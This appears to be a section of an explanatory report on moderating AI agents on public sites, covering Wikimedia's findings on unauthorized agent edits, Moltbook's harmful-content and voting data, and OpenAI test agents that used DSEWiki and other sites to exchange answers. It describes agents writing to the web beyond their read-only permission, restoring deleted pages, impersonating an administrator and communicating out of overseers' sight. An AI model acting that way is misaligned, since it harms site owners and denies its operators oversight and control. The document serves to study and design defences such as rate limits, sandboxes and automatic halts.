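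In November, the Wikimedia Foundation's *Tech News 2026* (2026) announced that Wikipedia's administrators can now block an account from creating pages in chosen parts of a wiki while still letting it edit existing ones. An account that makes decent corrections but writes poor articles could then keep making corrections. Permanent exclusion is a separate decision. Under Wikipedia's banning policy, the editing community, an elected Arbitration Committee and the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia's servers, can each ban a user.

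These powers don't help against an agent that nobody has noticed. On 5 October, the Wikimedia Foundation announced that it had found edits on its wikis that it attributes to OpenAI's agents. Nobody had requested approval for the edits, according to Help Net Security's *Rogue OpenAI agents made unauthorized Wikipedia edits and millions of requests* (2026). Almost all were test edits in "sandbox" pages, which on a wiki are practice areas that general readers don't see. A few changed the settings of a citation tool, and the foundation considers these potentially malicious.

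Agents that Wikimedia believes were OpenAI's also used Wikimedia's public note-taking tool. Some took notes about their tasks, and others tried to use it to fetch data from elsewhere. The introduction to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Des agents « voyous » d’OpenAI détectés dans des projets Wikimédia* (2026) describes a few of those attempts as successful, but the detailed section describes them as failures. Wikimedia found no evidence that agents had used its systems to coordinate or had compromised any data.

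The agents may have caused more trouble by reading data than by editing pages. They sent millions of automated requests, including hundreds of thousands of queries to a service for searching Wikidata, Wikimedia's database of facts. This traffic may have contributed to a partial outage of the service in May. The bot policy could hardly have prevented it, because approval by volunteer editors covers changes to pages, and an agent that only sends queries never appears in a page's history.

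Wikimedia published its findings about five months after the outage. It said the effort needed to investigate the activity and attribute it to an operator was itself a concern. OpenAI responded that it was working with Wikimedia to analyse the activity, according to Khaleej Times' *Wikipedia operator says OpenAI rogue agents made 'potentially malicious' edits* (2026).

### Who moderated Moltbook?

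At first, another agent, Matt Schlicht's bot Clawd Clawderberg, did most of the moderating on Moltbook. *The Moltbook Illusion* attributes the sudden silence of four hyperactive accounts after 5 February to action by the platform, but it is unknown whether a person or the bot intervened. A bot moderator can easily keep up with the volume of posts. But it may share the blind spots of the agents it moderates, and anyone can try to sway it with the same kind of text that influences other agents.

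Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*, written in Moltbook's first week, notes that the site tries to keep out people who post as bots, unlike other platforms, which try to keep bots out. Like platforms for people, it had spam, manipulation by cryptocurrency promoters and uncertainty about users' identities from the beginning.

Moderators can spot some of the manipulation only by comparing accounts. *Agents in the Wild* describes one operation that posted an identical token-minting message 2,411 times under 136 names. Each post looked like a routine transaction, and each name averaged only about 18 of them. Software finds exact copies easily, but an operator who varied the wording would be difficult to detect.

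After Meta bought the site in March, the terms of service changed to make users solely responsible for their agents. This helps to settle who is to blame after an incident, but it is unclear whether Meta has assigned people to look for harmful posts or still relies on Clawd Clawderberg. Ten accounts wrote about half of the posts in Exame's sample from June to September, so Meta evidently either was willing to let a few accounts dominate the site or failed to stop them.

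The most detailed measurements, by Zerhoudi and colleagues, end on 9 March, one day before Meta confirmed its purchase of Moltbook. Their findings on votes and harmful content therefore describe Moltbook under Schlicht, and conditions may have improved or worsened since.

### Votes as moderation

Ordinary Reddit users do a lot of moderation by downvoting bad comments, which the site then shows less prominently. Moltbook copied the voting buttons, but its agents hardly ever downvote.

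Of 6.7 million Moltbook comments, 1,084 (0.016%) received a downvote. Zerhoudi and colleagues compare this with human platforms, where downvotes typically make up 10 to 20% of all votes. But the Moltbook figure is a share of all comments, most of which received no votes. About 2.7% of comments, or roughly 181,000, had an upvote. Even among comments with a vote, only about 0.6% had a downvote.

Moltbook's own software marked 72,342 comments and 131,657 posts as spam, or about 67 flagged comments for each one that agents downvoted. Agents may have downvoted so rarely partly because their instructions encouraged upvotes and partly because developers train chatbots to be agreeable. Both would be fairly easy to change in an experiment.

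Upvotes were no better a guide to quality. *Agents in the Wild* reports that posts its detector classified as attacks had an average score of 309, compared with 51 for other posts. The paper concludes that the platform's ranking amplified harmful content. However, the four highest-scoring posts on the site, all classified as attacks, had between 585,886 and 730,718 points each. These scores probably didn't come from genuine votes, since the dataset included only 27,269 agents. Mass-registered accounts could have produced them, or a flaw in the voting system that another agent had publicly described.

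These four posts, whose scores are suspicious, account for most of the sixfold difference in average score. The detector found 15,915 attacks in posts and comments together, so there were at most that many attack posts, with a combined score of at most 4.9 million. The four posts account for 2.8 million of that. Without them, the average falls to 136 or less, which could still be well above 51.

### How much of the content was harmful?

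Zerhoudi and colleagues used software that labelled 7.2% of posts and comments as malicious, and others as toxic or manipulative. The ten most harmful accounts produced 141,258 items with at least one of these labels, or 20.5% of all such items. This implies a total of about 689,000 labelled items, about 28% of the content they classified. If each item had only one label, toxic and manipulative items together made up about 20% of that content.

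Those numbers are alarming, but they are estimates from a classifier that labeled text without information about its purpose. It could mislabel a post that repeats much of a scam to warn other agents about it. The classifier was also supposed to separate harmful content that an agent was instructed to produce from harmful content that the model produced by itself. Operators' instructions are not public, so the text of a post offers only indirect evidence of whether the agent was following them. The share of harmful items can also be high when most agents never post any, if a few accounts repeat the same message thousands of times.

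*Agents in the Wild* gives a much lower figure for attacks, about 4% of content in the site's first nine days. Its detector matches word patterns and clearly miscategorizes some posts. For example, it classed the post about the flaw in the voting system as an attempt to inject instructions into other agents. The two papers' percentages cover different periods and use different definitions of harm, so neither confirms the other.

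Leaked secrets are a more concrete problem. A scan in the same paper found 572 strings that looked like access keys. Zerhoudi and colleagues also found real credentials in their data and report that such leaks stayed online without moderation. A moderator would have needed little judgment to decide to delete these posts. Software could also have blocked many of them before publication, since access keys often have a recognisable format.

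### Do agents warn each other?

Manik and Wang were more optimistic about the agents' own behaviour. In their study of 39,026 Moltbook posts, 18.4% contained language encouraging other agents to act, according to *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026). Posts with instructions were more likely than others to draw replies that cautioned against risky behaviour, and toxic replies were rare. Manik and Wang took this as a sign that agents can enforce norms without a central moderator.

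The cautionary replies are evidence for that view. Language models are usually polite regardless of what they are replying to, so the rarity of toxic replies does not support it.

*Agents in the Wild* found that 7.5% of replies to attack posts were defensive, 4.9% went along with the attack, and 17.0% discussed it as a philosophical question. Attack posts averaged 8 comments, or about 0.6 warnings and 0.4 compliant replies each, counting every defensive reply as a warning. If each reply had an independent 7.5% chance of being a warning, a post with 8 replies would have a 46% chance of receiving at least one. The true share of attack posts with a warning is probably lower, because a few posts attracted thousands of comments and many had very few.

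One advantage agents have over human moderators is speed. In those first nine days, the median first comment came after 16 seconds. A warning posted that quickly could reach most of a post's readers. It could also be more persuasive than the small share of warnings among the comments suggests. In the OpenClaw experiments, agents were especially likely to follow false advice when every comment agreed with it. A single dissenting reply would break that unanimity, but nobody seems to have tested how much this helps.

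Another result makes the frequency of warnings uncertain. Zerhoudi and colleagues classified how comments relate to the posts they respond to, and found conflict in only 0.01% of cases. If just 3% of comments were replies to attacks, and 7.5% of those replies were warnings, warnings would make up over 0.2% of all comments. Either most warnings did not count as conflict in this classification, or at least one of the classifiers was badly wrong.

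An agent can warn others not to follow an instruction in a post, but it can't delete the post or tell the operator that an agent has already followed the instruction.

### DSEWiki

DSEWiki is about 25 years old and, like Wikipedia, lets visitors edit its pages. In spring 2026, agents that OpenAI was running on timed research questions used the wiki to exchange answers. According to the researchers who later discovered the episode, the agents had permission to read the web but not to write to it.

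Seetharaman and Satter first reported the incident for Reuters on 4 September, in *Exclusive-OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, and gave a figure of more than 15,000 edits by agents. German reports give a total of about 18,000 posts, made under more than 3,700 names according to ifun.de's *Ki-Agenten entdecken deutsches Wiki als Kommunikationskanal*. That is an average of about five posts per name, so a posting limit on each name would have had little effect.

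| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24 May | Agents begin to post collections of links |
| 2 June | A moderator notices and cleans up |
| 16 June | A surge begins, with about 13,000 edits over the next week |
| 19 June | Agents notice the deletions and create backup pages |
| 21 June | Visitors linked to OpenAI appear on the site |
| 22 June | The agents' activity drops to zero |
| 1–2 July | A last burst of edits, on a different topic |

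Most of these dates come from Willison (2026), *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*. ifun.de reported the visits of 21 June.

The moderator noticed the first posts after nine days, which is quite fast for a site with hardly any activity. Seen on their own, the posts probably looked like ordinary spam, so deleting them was sensible, but it didn't prevent the surge two weeks later. By then, the agents were writing new posts faster than the administrator could delete them, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI-KI umging Kontrollen über deutschsprachiges Wiki*. Reviewing that week's edits at 30 seconds each would have taken 108 hours.

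Deletion also became less effective because the agents responded to it. They discussed the cleanup on the wiki and posted copies of their pages elsewhere on the site. Unlike a spam program that ignores deletions, they could restore a deleted page as long as one of them still had the text. Some agents posed as an administrator, using an account with an almost identical name, so other users could not be sure which notices came from the real administrator.

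About half the usernames suggested a connection with OpenAI, but anyone can put a company's name in a username. Unlike approved Wikipedia bots, the accounts had no named person to contact. The server logs pointed largely to Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses, as do many other customers. A volunteer could perhaps have complained to Microsoft or OpenAI, but it is not known whether anyone did, because Reuters could not reach the wiki's operator.

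### Why did the agents stop?

OpenAI later confirmed that the agents were its own. Their activity ended abruptly around 22 June, a day after visits linked to OpenAI began. According to Nolan, the researchers infer that employees discovered the message board and shut the agents down. This is the most likely explanation, but OpenAI has not confirmed it.

The tests might also have ended on schedule, and employees might have visited the wiki because they found it in the records of completed runs. Seetharaman and Satter's sources said in early September that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident "weeks ago", which sounds more like August than June. Both accounts could be true if the employees who saw the wiki in June did not tell the officials who dealt with it later. Something similar happened with the message board on OpenAI's package service.

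The burst of edits on 1 and 2 July suggests that OpenAI did not fully solve the problem in June. If the company did stop the first agents, it must have missed some or started others that could still write to the wiki.

There is little reason to think the moderator's deletions ended the activity. The agents had already found a way to continue despite them, and they made most of their edits after the first cleanup. In early September, two months after the agents left, the wiki began requiring a password to edit. This should make a repeat harder, but casual visitors can no longer correct a page without an account.

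### Other affected sites

The same agents had left messages on other sites, most of which seem to have been unmonitored. According to Satter and Seetharaman in *Exclusive-OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, six sets of investigators agree that there were more than ten such sites, with individual counts as high as 23. The sites include a chemistry wiki that a high school teacher set up in 2008, personal websites in Poland and link-shortening services at two universities. Reuters could not verify every claim.

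The investigators found many of these sites by searching for text and usernames that had also appeared on DSEWiki. A moderator on one small site had no such material to compare against. According to Axios, most of the volunteers' finds consist of only a handful of posts. A few strange posts on an old wiki are recognisable as part of a large population only when someone compares them with posts on other sites.

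Finding the posts doesn't reveal who ran the agents, either. Axios reported in September that volunteers had not yet traced most of the new sites to any company, and that OpenAI had acknowledged only DSEWiki. By then OpenAI had promised rules for disclosing such incidents. It had also sent the European Commission a report about the wiki, though such a report doesn't help site owners who never hear about it. Nolan says the Commission confirmed the report but didn't say when it arrived.

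### Removing posts and reaching the operator

A moderator who reaches an agent's operator can get the agent's activity stopped, including on sites the moderator doesn't know about, whereas deleting a post removes only that post. On DSEWiki, about 13,000 of the 18,000 posts came in the week after 16 June. If the moderator had been able to alert OpenAI on 2 June, and OpenAI had stopped the agents within a few days, most of the posts would not have appeared.

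That second condition may not hold. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs on the package service in May and June and let the tests continue. A message from a volunteer at an obscure wiki might well have received less attention than an internal alarm. Contacting the operator helps only if someone there reads the message and has the authority to stop the agents.

Wikipedia's policy gives bot operators a reason to respond to complaints. If they ignore complaints, their bot is soon blocked, and they have to convince other editors before it can run again. The block also works while the operator is asleep or refuses to cooperate. Moltbook can likewise suspend an account and, for agents whose owners completed the sign-up, email the owner. But owners can easily register another agent, so a suspension gives most of them less reason to respond than a Wikipedia block does.

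Contacting operators does little good when they want their agents to cause harm, because all they learn from a complaint is that somebody has noticed. Moderators then have to rely on blocks, deletions and passwords, which are hard to use at scale. OpenAI, by contrast, seems not to have wanted to fill a German wiki with messages, and it could have stopped its agents with far less effort than the moderator needed to clean up after them.

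Selena Deckelmann, Wikimedia's chief product and technology officer, wants AI companies to make their agents easy for nonprofit websites to identify, so that the sites can choose how the agents interact with them. A signed label on each request could name the operator and give an address for complaints. The company's network equipment would have to add the label, outside the agents' control, because agents that impersonate an administrator can also write a false label. Until something like this exists, site owners depend on companies to contact them. Helmut Leitner, who hosts DSEWiki and five other affected wikis, told Satter and Seetharaman in September, eleven weeks after the surge ended, that OpenAI had not been in touch.

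## How can the three controls be combined, and at what cost?

DSEWiki's moderator could only delete pages, which was not enough. A site-wide limit of 500 edits a day would have cut the agents' edits in the worst week from about 13,000 to at most 3,500, and the time needed to review them from 108 hours to 29. But the agents would have used up the allowance early each day and locked out the wiki's few human editors.

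Rate limits give moderators more time to review posts. Moderators catch harm that counting posts can't detect, such as a single post containing somebody's password. Sandboxes limit the damage from posts that moderators miss, because an agent that believes bad advice to install a program can't install it on a company's servers if the agent has no access to them.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government in August 2026, suggests linking rate limits to human review. An organisation sets a maximum review load per person, and when the load exceeds it, the system has to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. On a forum, this would stop the backlog from growing without limit, but harmless agents would have to wait on busy days.

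### When the layers fail together

Suppose three checks each miss one harmful action in ten. If their failures are independent, all three miss the same action once in 1,000 cases. Now suppose that 1% of harmful actions coincide with a fault that disables all three checks at once:

share that gets through = 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 0.011

Eleven times as many harmful actions get through, nearly all because of the shared fault. Improving one of the checks would barely change the total. For this reason, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, expect layered defences to be robust only if their failures are largely uncorrelated.

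The layers of a forum can easily share a weakness:

| Layer | Needs to know the operator? | Needs the activity log? | Needs a language model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quota per operator | Yes | No, only a counter | No |
| Limit on the whole forum | No | No, only a counter | No |
| No access to production systems | No | No | No |
| Flagging program | No | No | Usually |
| Moderators | To suspend or contact operators | To investigate | If they review only flagged posts |
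| Automatic halt | No | Usually | Only if it judges content |

Moltbook's open database disabled several layers of control at once. It defeated the limits on each account. It also meant that a moderator who suspended an agent might have punished the wrong operator, and that a post could change after somebody had vetted it. A limit on the whole forum would at least have still worked despite the stolen keys, because it doesn't depend on identity.

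A shared log is a less obvious weakness. If it stops recording, the automatic halt never triggers and the moderators assume that little is happening. An alarm for missing entries is a simple remedy, because a forum with thousands of active agents should never go ten minutes without a new entry.

Defences that use language models may also share errors. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) found that 53.3% of 92 papers proposing or testing agent defences use a second model to check what an agent reads or does, more than any other approach. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites Kim and colleagues' comparison of over 350 language models, in which two models that were both wrong gave the same answer about 60% of the time.

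Agents built on different models can still make the same error, as happened in AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes how, in 2025, one agent invented a list of 93 contacts and another created an empty file with a matching name. Four agents then searched for the list for four days. People repeatedly told them that it did not exist, but the search ended only when a person stepped in to stop it.

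### What governments and researchers recommend

On 1 May 2026, the American cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (CISA, 2026). The guidance is for organisations that design, develop, deploy or operate agents, according to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026). AutoKaam's *Five Eyes Guts Agentic Rollouts, Bleeds the Productivity Pitch* quotes the guidance's advice to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until security practices and standards mature.

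*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends giving agents their own identities in an organisation's access system, so that they don't use a person's credentials. This advice draws on a framework for agents that Singapore published in January.

The Australian report itself offers a menu of controls and leaves the choice to each organisation. It distinguishes three settings by who can enforce rules:

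- One organisation governs all the agents, as in a company's test runs.
- Several organisations accept common rules, as in a marketplace for agents.
- Agents meet on the open internet, where nobody governs them all.

A deployment can move from one setting to another without anyone deciding to move it. OpenAI's test runs were in the first setting until agents began writing on other people's websites. After that, OpenAI could still stop its agents, but could not delete their messages or restrict who else read them.

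Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind make a more ambitious proposal, in which agents trade services inside a market with controlled borders. They argue for this because artificial general intelligence, an AI system able to do any task that people routinely do, might first emerge from a network of less capable agents. Agents would get outside data through approved gateways instead of browsing the web, and a person would check their output before it affected real systems. Each agent would have an identity tied to a legally verified owner and might have to put down a deposit before taking on risky work.

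The market could also charge agents for adding redundant text to a shared database, with a high fee for a contribution that was 95% the same as existing entries. A similar fee on Moltbook would have made posting the same token-minting message 2,411 times expensive, but agents would also have paid to repeat a useful warning. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that redundancy is sometimes desirable.

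*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) says that a fully sealed market would be useless, but that a market with openings always carries some risk that a crisis inside it will spread to the real economy. It also concedes that agents could overwhelm or manipulate the people who check what leaves the market.

Most of this advice is untested on large populations of agents:

| Recommendation | Who makes it | Closest test |
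|---|---|---|
| Limit each reviewer's load | *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* | None on a forum. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused fewer dangerous commands after 50 or more requests |
| Plant errors to check whether reviewers notice | *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* | The same experiment used this method, and only 13.6% of testers refused the planted command |
| Give every agent its own sandbox | Tomašev and colleagues | Tencent's audit found that separate containers can still exchange data |
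| Tie every agent to a verified owner | Both | None at this scale |
| Halt activity automatically, in stages | Both | None with agents, but stock exchanges have long experience |

### Automatic halts and shutdown switches

An automatic halt pauses agents until someone restarts them, while a shutdown switch ends their runs. Both can act within seconds, long before a moderator understands what is happening.

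Software has to be able to measure whatever triggers a halt. Tomašev and colleagues suggest halting when transactions between agents suddenly rise, when one group takes an unusual share of resources, or when agents create new tools at an unusual rate. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that thresholds are hard to set and recommends hiding them from participants so that agents can't stay just below them.

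A halt can begin with a few fast agents or one part of a market, and extend to everything non-essential if the smaller halt fails. The main difficulty in a shutdown is reaching every agent, because an agent may have started others that can keep running after it stops. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that the shutdown signal pass to all of these other agents, and that every agent have a time limit in case the signal fails.

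No single company can halt agents across several platforms. The same report notes that nobody has brought the operators together to agree on a procedure, and that it is unclear what legal protection a company would have if it interrupted everyone's business.

Tomašev and colleagues would allow a restart only after someone has classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it. OpenAI's experience in July supports this, because its agents were back on the internet within days of a repair that fixed only the known flaws.

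False alarms are the main drawback. If a forum checks its trigger every hour and 0.1% of the checks cause a false alarm, it will halt about nine times a year. If each restart takes two hours, the forum loses about 18 hours a year, which hardly matters for forum posts. The same interruption could do serious harm if the agents were processing urgent medical orders, so there needs to be a list of activities that may continue during a halt.

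Stock exchanges provide the best-known precedent. Automated trading contributed to the American "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, in which shares temporarily lost roughly $1 trillion in value, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*. The joint investigation by two American market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, contains evidence for and against halts. An automatic safeguard paused trading in a major stock-index futures contract for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover. But many individual shares, which traded elsewhere without a coordinated halt, continued to fall. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of moments before.

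The timing suggests that the pause helped, but a single crash can't show what would have happened without it. Individual shares kept falling, which suggests that halting one platform may not stop agents that use several, because the others keep running.

China's experience was worse. In January 2016, it introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes when a main share index moved by 5% and closed the market for the day when it moved by 7%. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, and the regulator then suspended the rule. One explanation is that investors hurried to sell before a halt could stop them, which economists call the magnet effect. Agents that know a forum's threshold might also hurry to post, which is another reason to keep it secret. But the effect may be weaker among agents, because a delayed post usually harms an agent much less than a delayed sale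 harms an investor.

### What does a more suspicious agent cost?

Another approach is to make agents less willing to follow each other's instructions, which lowers the chance of adoption, *p*, in the spread model. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues tested this in *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (2025), using a simulated chemistry laboratory with seven agents running on OpenAI models from 2024. They gave one agent a malicious instruction and counted how often the group avoided causing an explosion.

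The defences were written safety instructions and "vaccines", which are false memories of safely handling a malicious request. Each had a passive version, which only made agents cautious, and an active version, which also encouraged them to counteract the attack.

| Defence | Runs without an explosion |
|---|---|
| None | 76.7% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% |
| Active instructions | 87.8% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% |
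| Active vaccine | 90.0% |

All four defences helped on average, but each percentage comes from only 180 runs, so the active vaccine's lead over the two kinds of instructions is just four or five runs. The results also varied by model. With GPT-4o mini, the passive vaccine did not help, while the active one raised the success rate from 50.0% to 86.1%.

To measure the defences' side effects, Peigné and colleagues asked agents to follow harmless but unusual instructions. They report that the defences tended to reduce cooperation, which is the "tax" in their paper's title. In some models, the safest agents tended to be more suspicious and therefore less cooperative, but they call this trade-off only a potential one.

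The experiment didn't test rate limits, sandboxes or moderators, so it doesn't measure their downsides. Following odd requests is also only a rough measure of collaboration, because an agent that asks why it should do something strange may collaborate better than one that simply does it.

Other defences have more obvious drawbacks. *A Survey on Agentic Security* notes that requiring several agents to agree on each decision multiplies computing costs, and that vaccines need constant updating as new attacks appear. Tomašev and colleagues point out that safety checks can make careful agents slower and more expensive, so customers may choose careless ones. They suggest safety certificates that let careful agents charge more, but this works only if customers value the certificates.

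### One harmful post among 10,000 agents

Consider a forum where 2,000 operators run 10,000 agents, which together write 10,000 posts a day. (The numbers in this example are invented.) The forum combines the controls as follows:

- Each operator may publish 20 posts a day across all their agents, and a new operator only 3 on the first day.
- The rules forbid agents with credentials for production systems.
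- Posting halts automatically at 1,250 posts in an hour, three times the normal rate.
- A program flags 95% of harmful posts and 5% of harmless ones.
- Five moderators work 40 hours a week each, which averages 29 hours of review a day.

If 1% of posts are harmful, the program flags about 590 a day, which take five hours to review. The moderators also read a random tenth of the unflagged posts, which takes another eight hours. This leaves them time for difficult cases, although on average barely more than one moderator is on duty at a time. At $20 an hour, the moderators cost $208,000 a year, or $104 per operator.

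Now suppose a new operator's agent recommends a software package with a known security hole. The quota allows the post because it is the operator's first that day. Assume each post gets 50 readers, spread evenly over a day, and 5% of them believe the advice and each repeat it in one post.

If the program flags the post and a moderator deletes it after two hours, about four agents have read it. On average, 0.2 of them believe it, so the advice soon dies out. If the program misses the post, all 50 readers see it and an average of 2.5 believe it. The program will probably also miss the versions that believers post, because they word the same claim differently. The average number of new posts with the advice then grows from 1 on the first day to 2.5, 6 and 16 on the next three days, or about 25 in total.

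The automatic halt is not triggered, because the agents post the advice in place of other posts and the total volume stays normal. The random sample is more useful because, after four days, it has a 93% chance of having included at least one of the 25 posts, though the moderator still has to recognise the advice as harmful. The moderator can then search for the package's name, delete the posts and contact the operators, whose identities the forum knows because of its quotas.

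The halt would work against a sudden flood, but somebody could also trigger it deliberately to silence the forum. That takes 833 extra posts in an hour, which 42 established operators or 278 new accounts could publish within their quotas. The forum could respond to a moderate rise by holding only new accounts' posts for approval, but this wouldn't stop the 42 established operators.

The ban on production credentials is the step most likely to fail. The forum can't check whether operators follow it, because the agents run on the operators' own computers. Many people also want the same agent to read the forum and work on their code. If one operator in five ignores the ban, about five of the 25 agents that repeated the advice could install the package on a live system before a moderator finds the first post. The forum could enforce the ban by running all the agents on its own servers, but the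 agents would then lose access to the private files and tools that make them useful.
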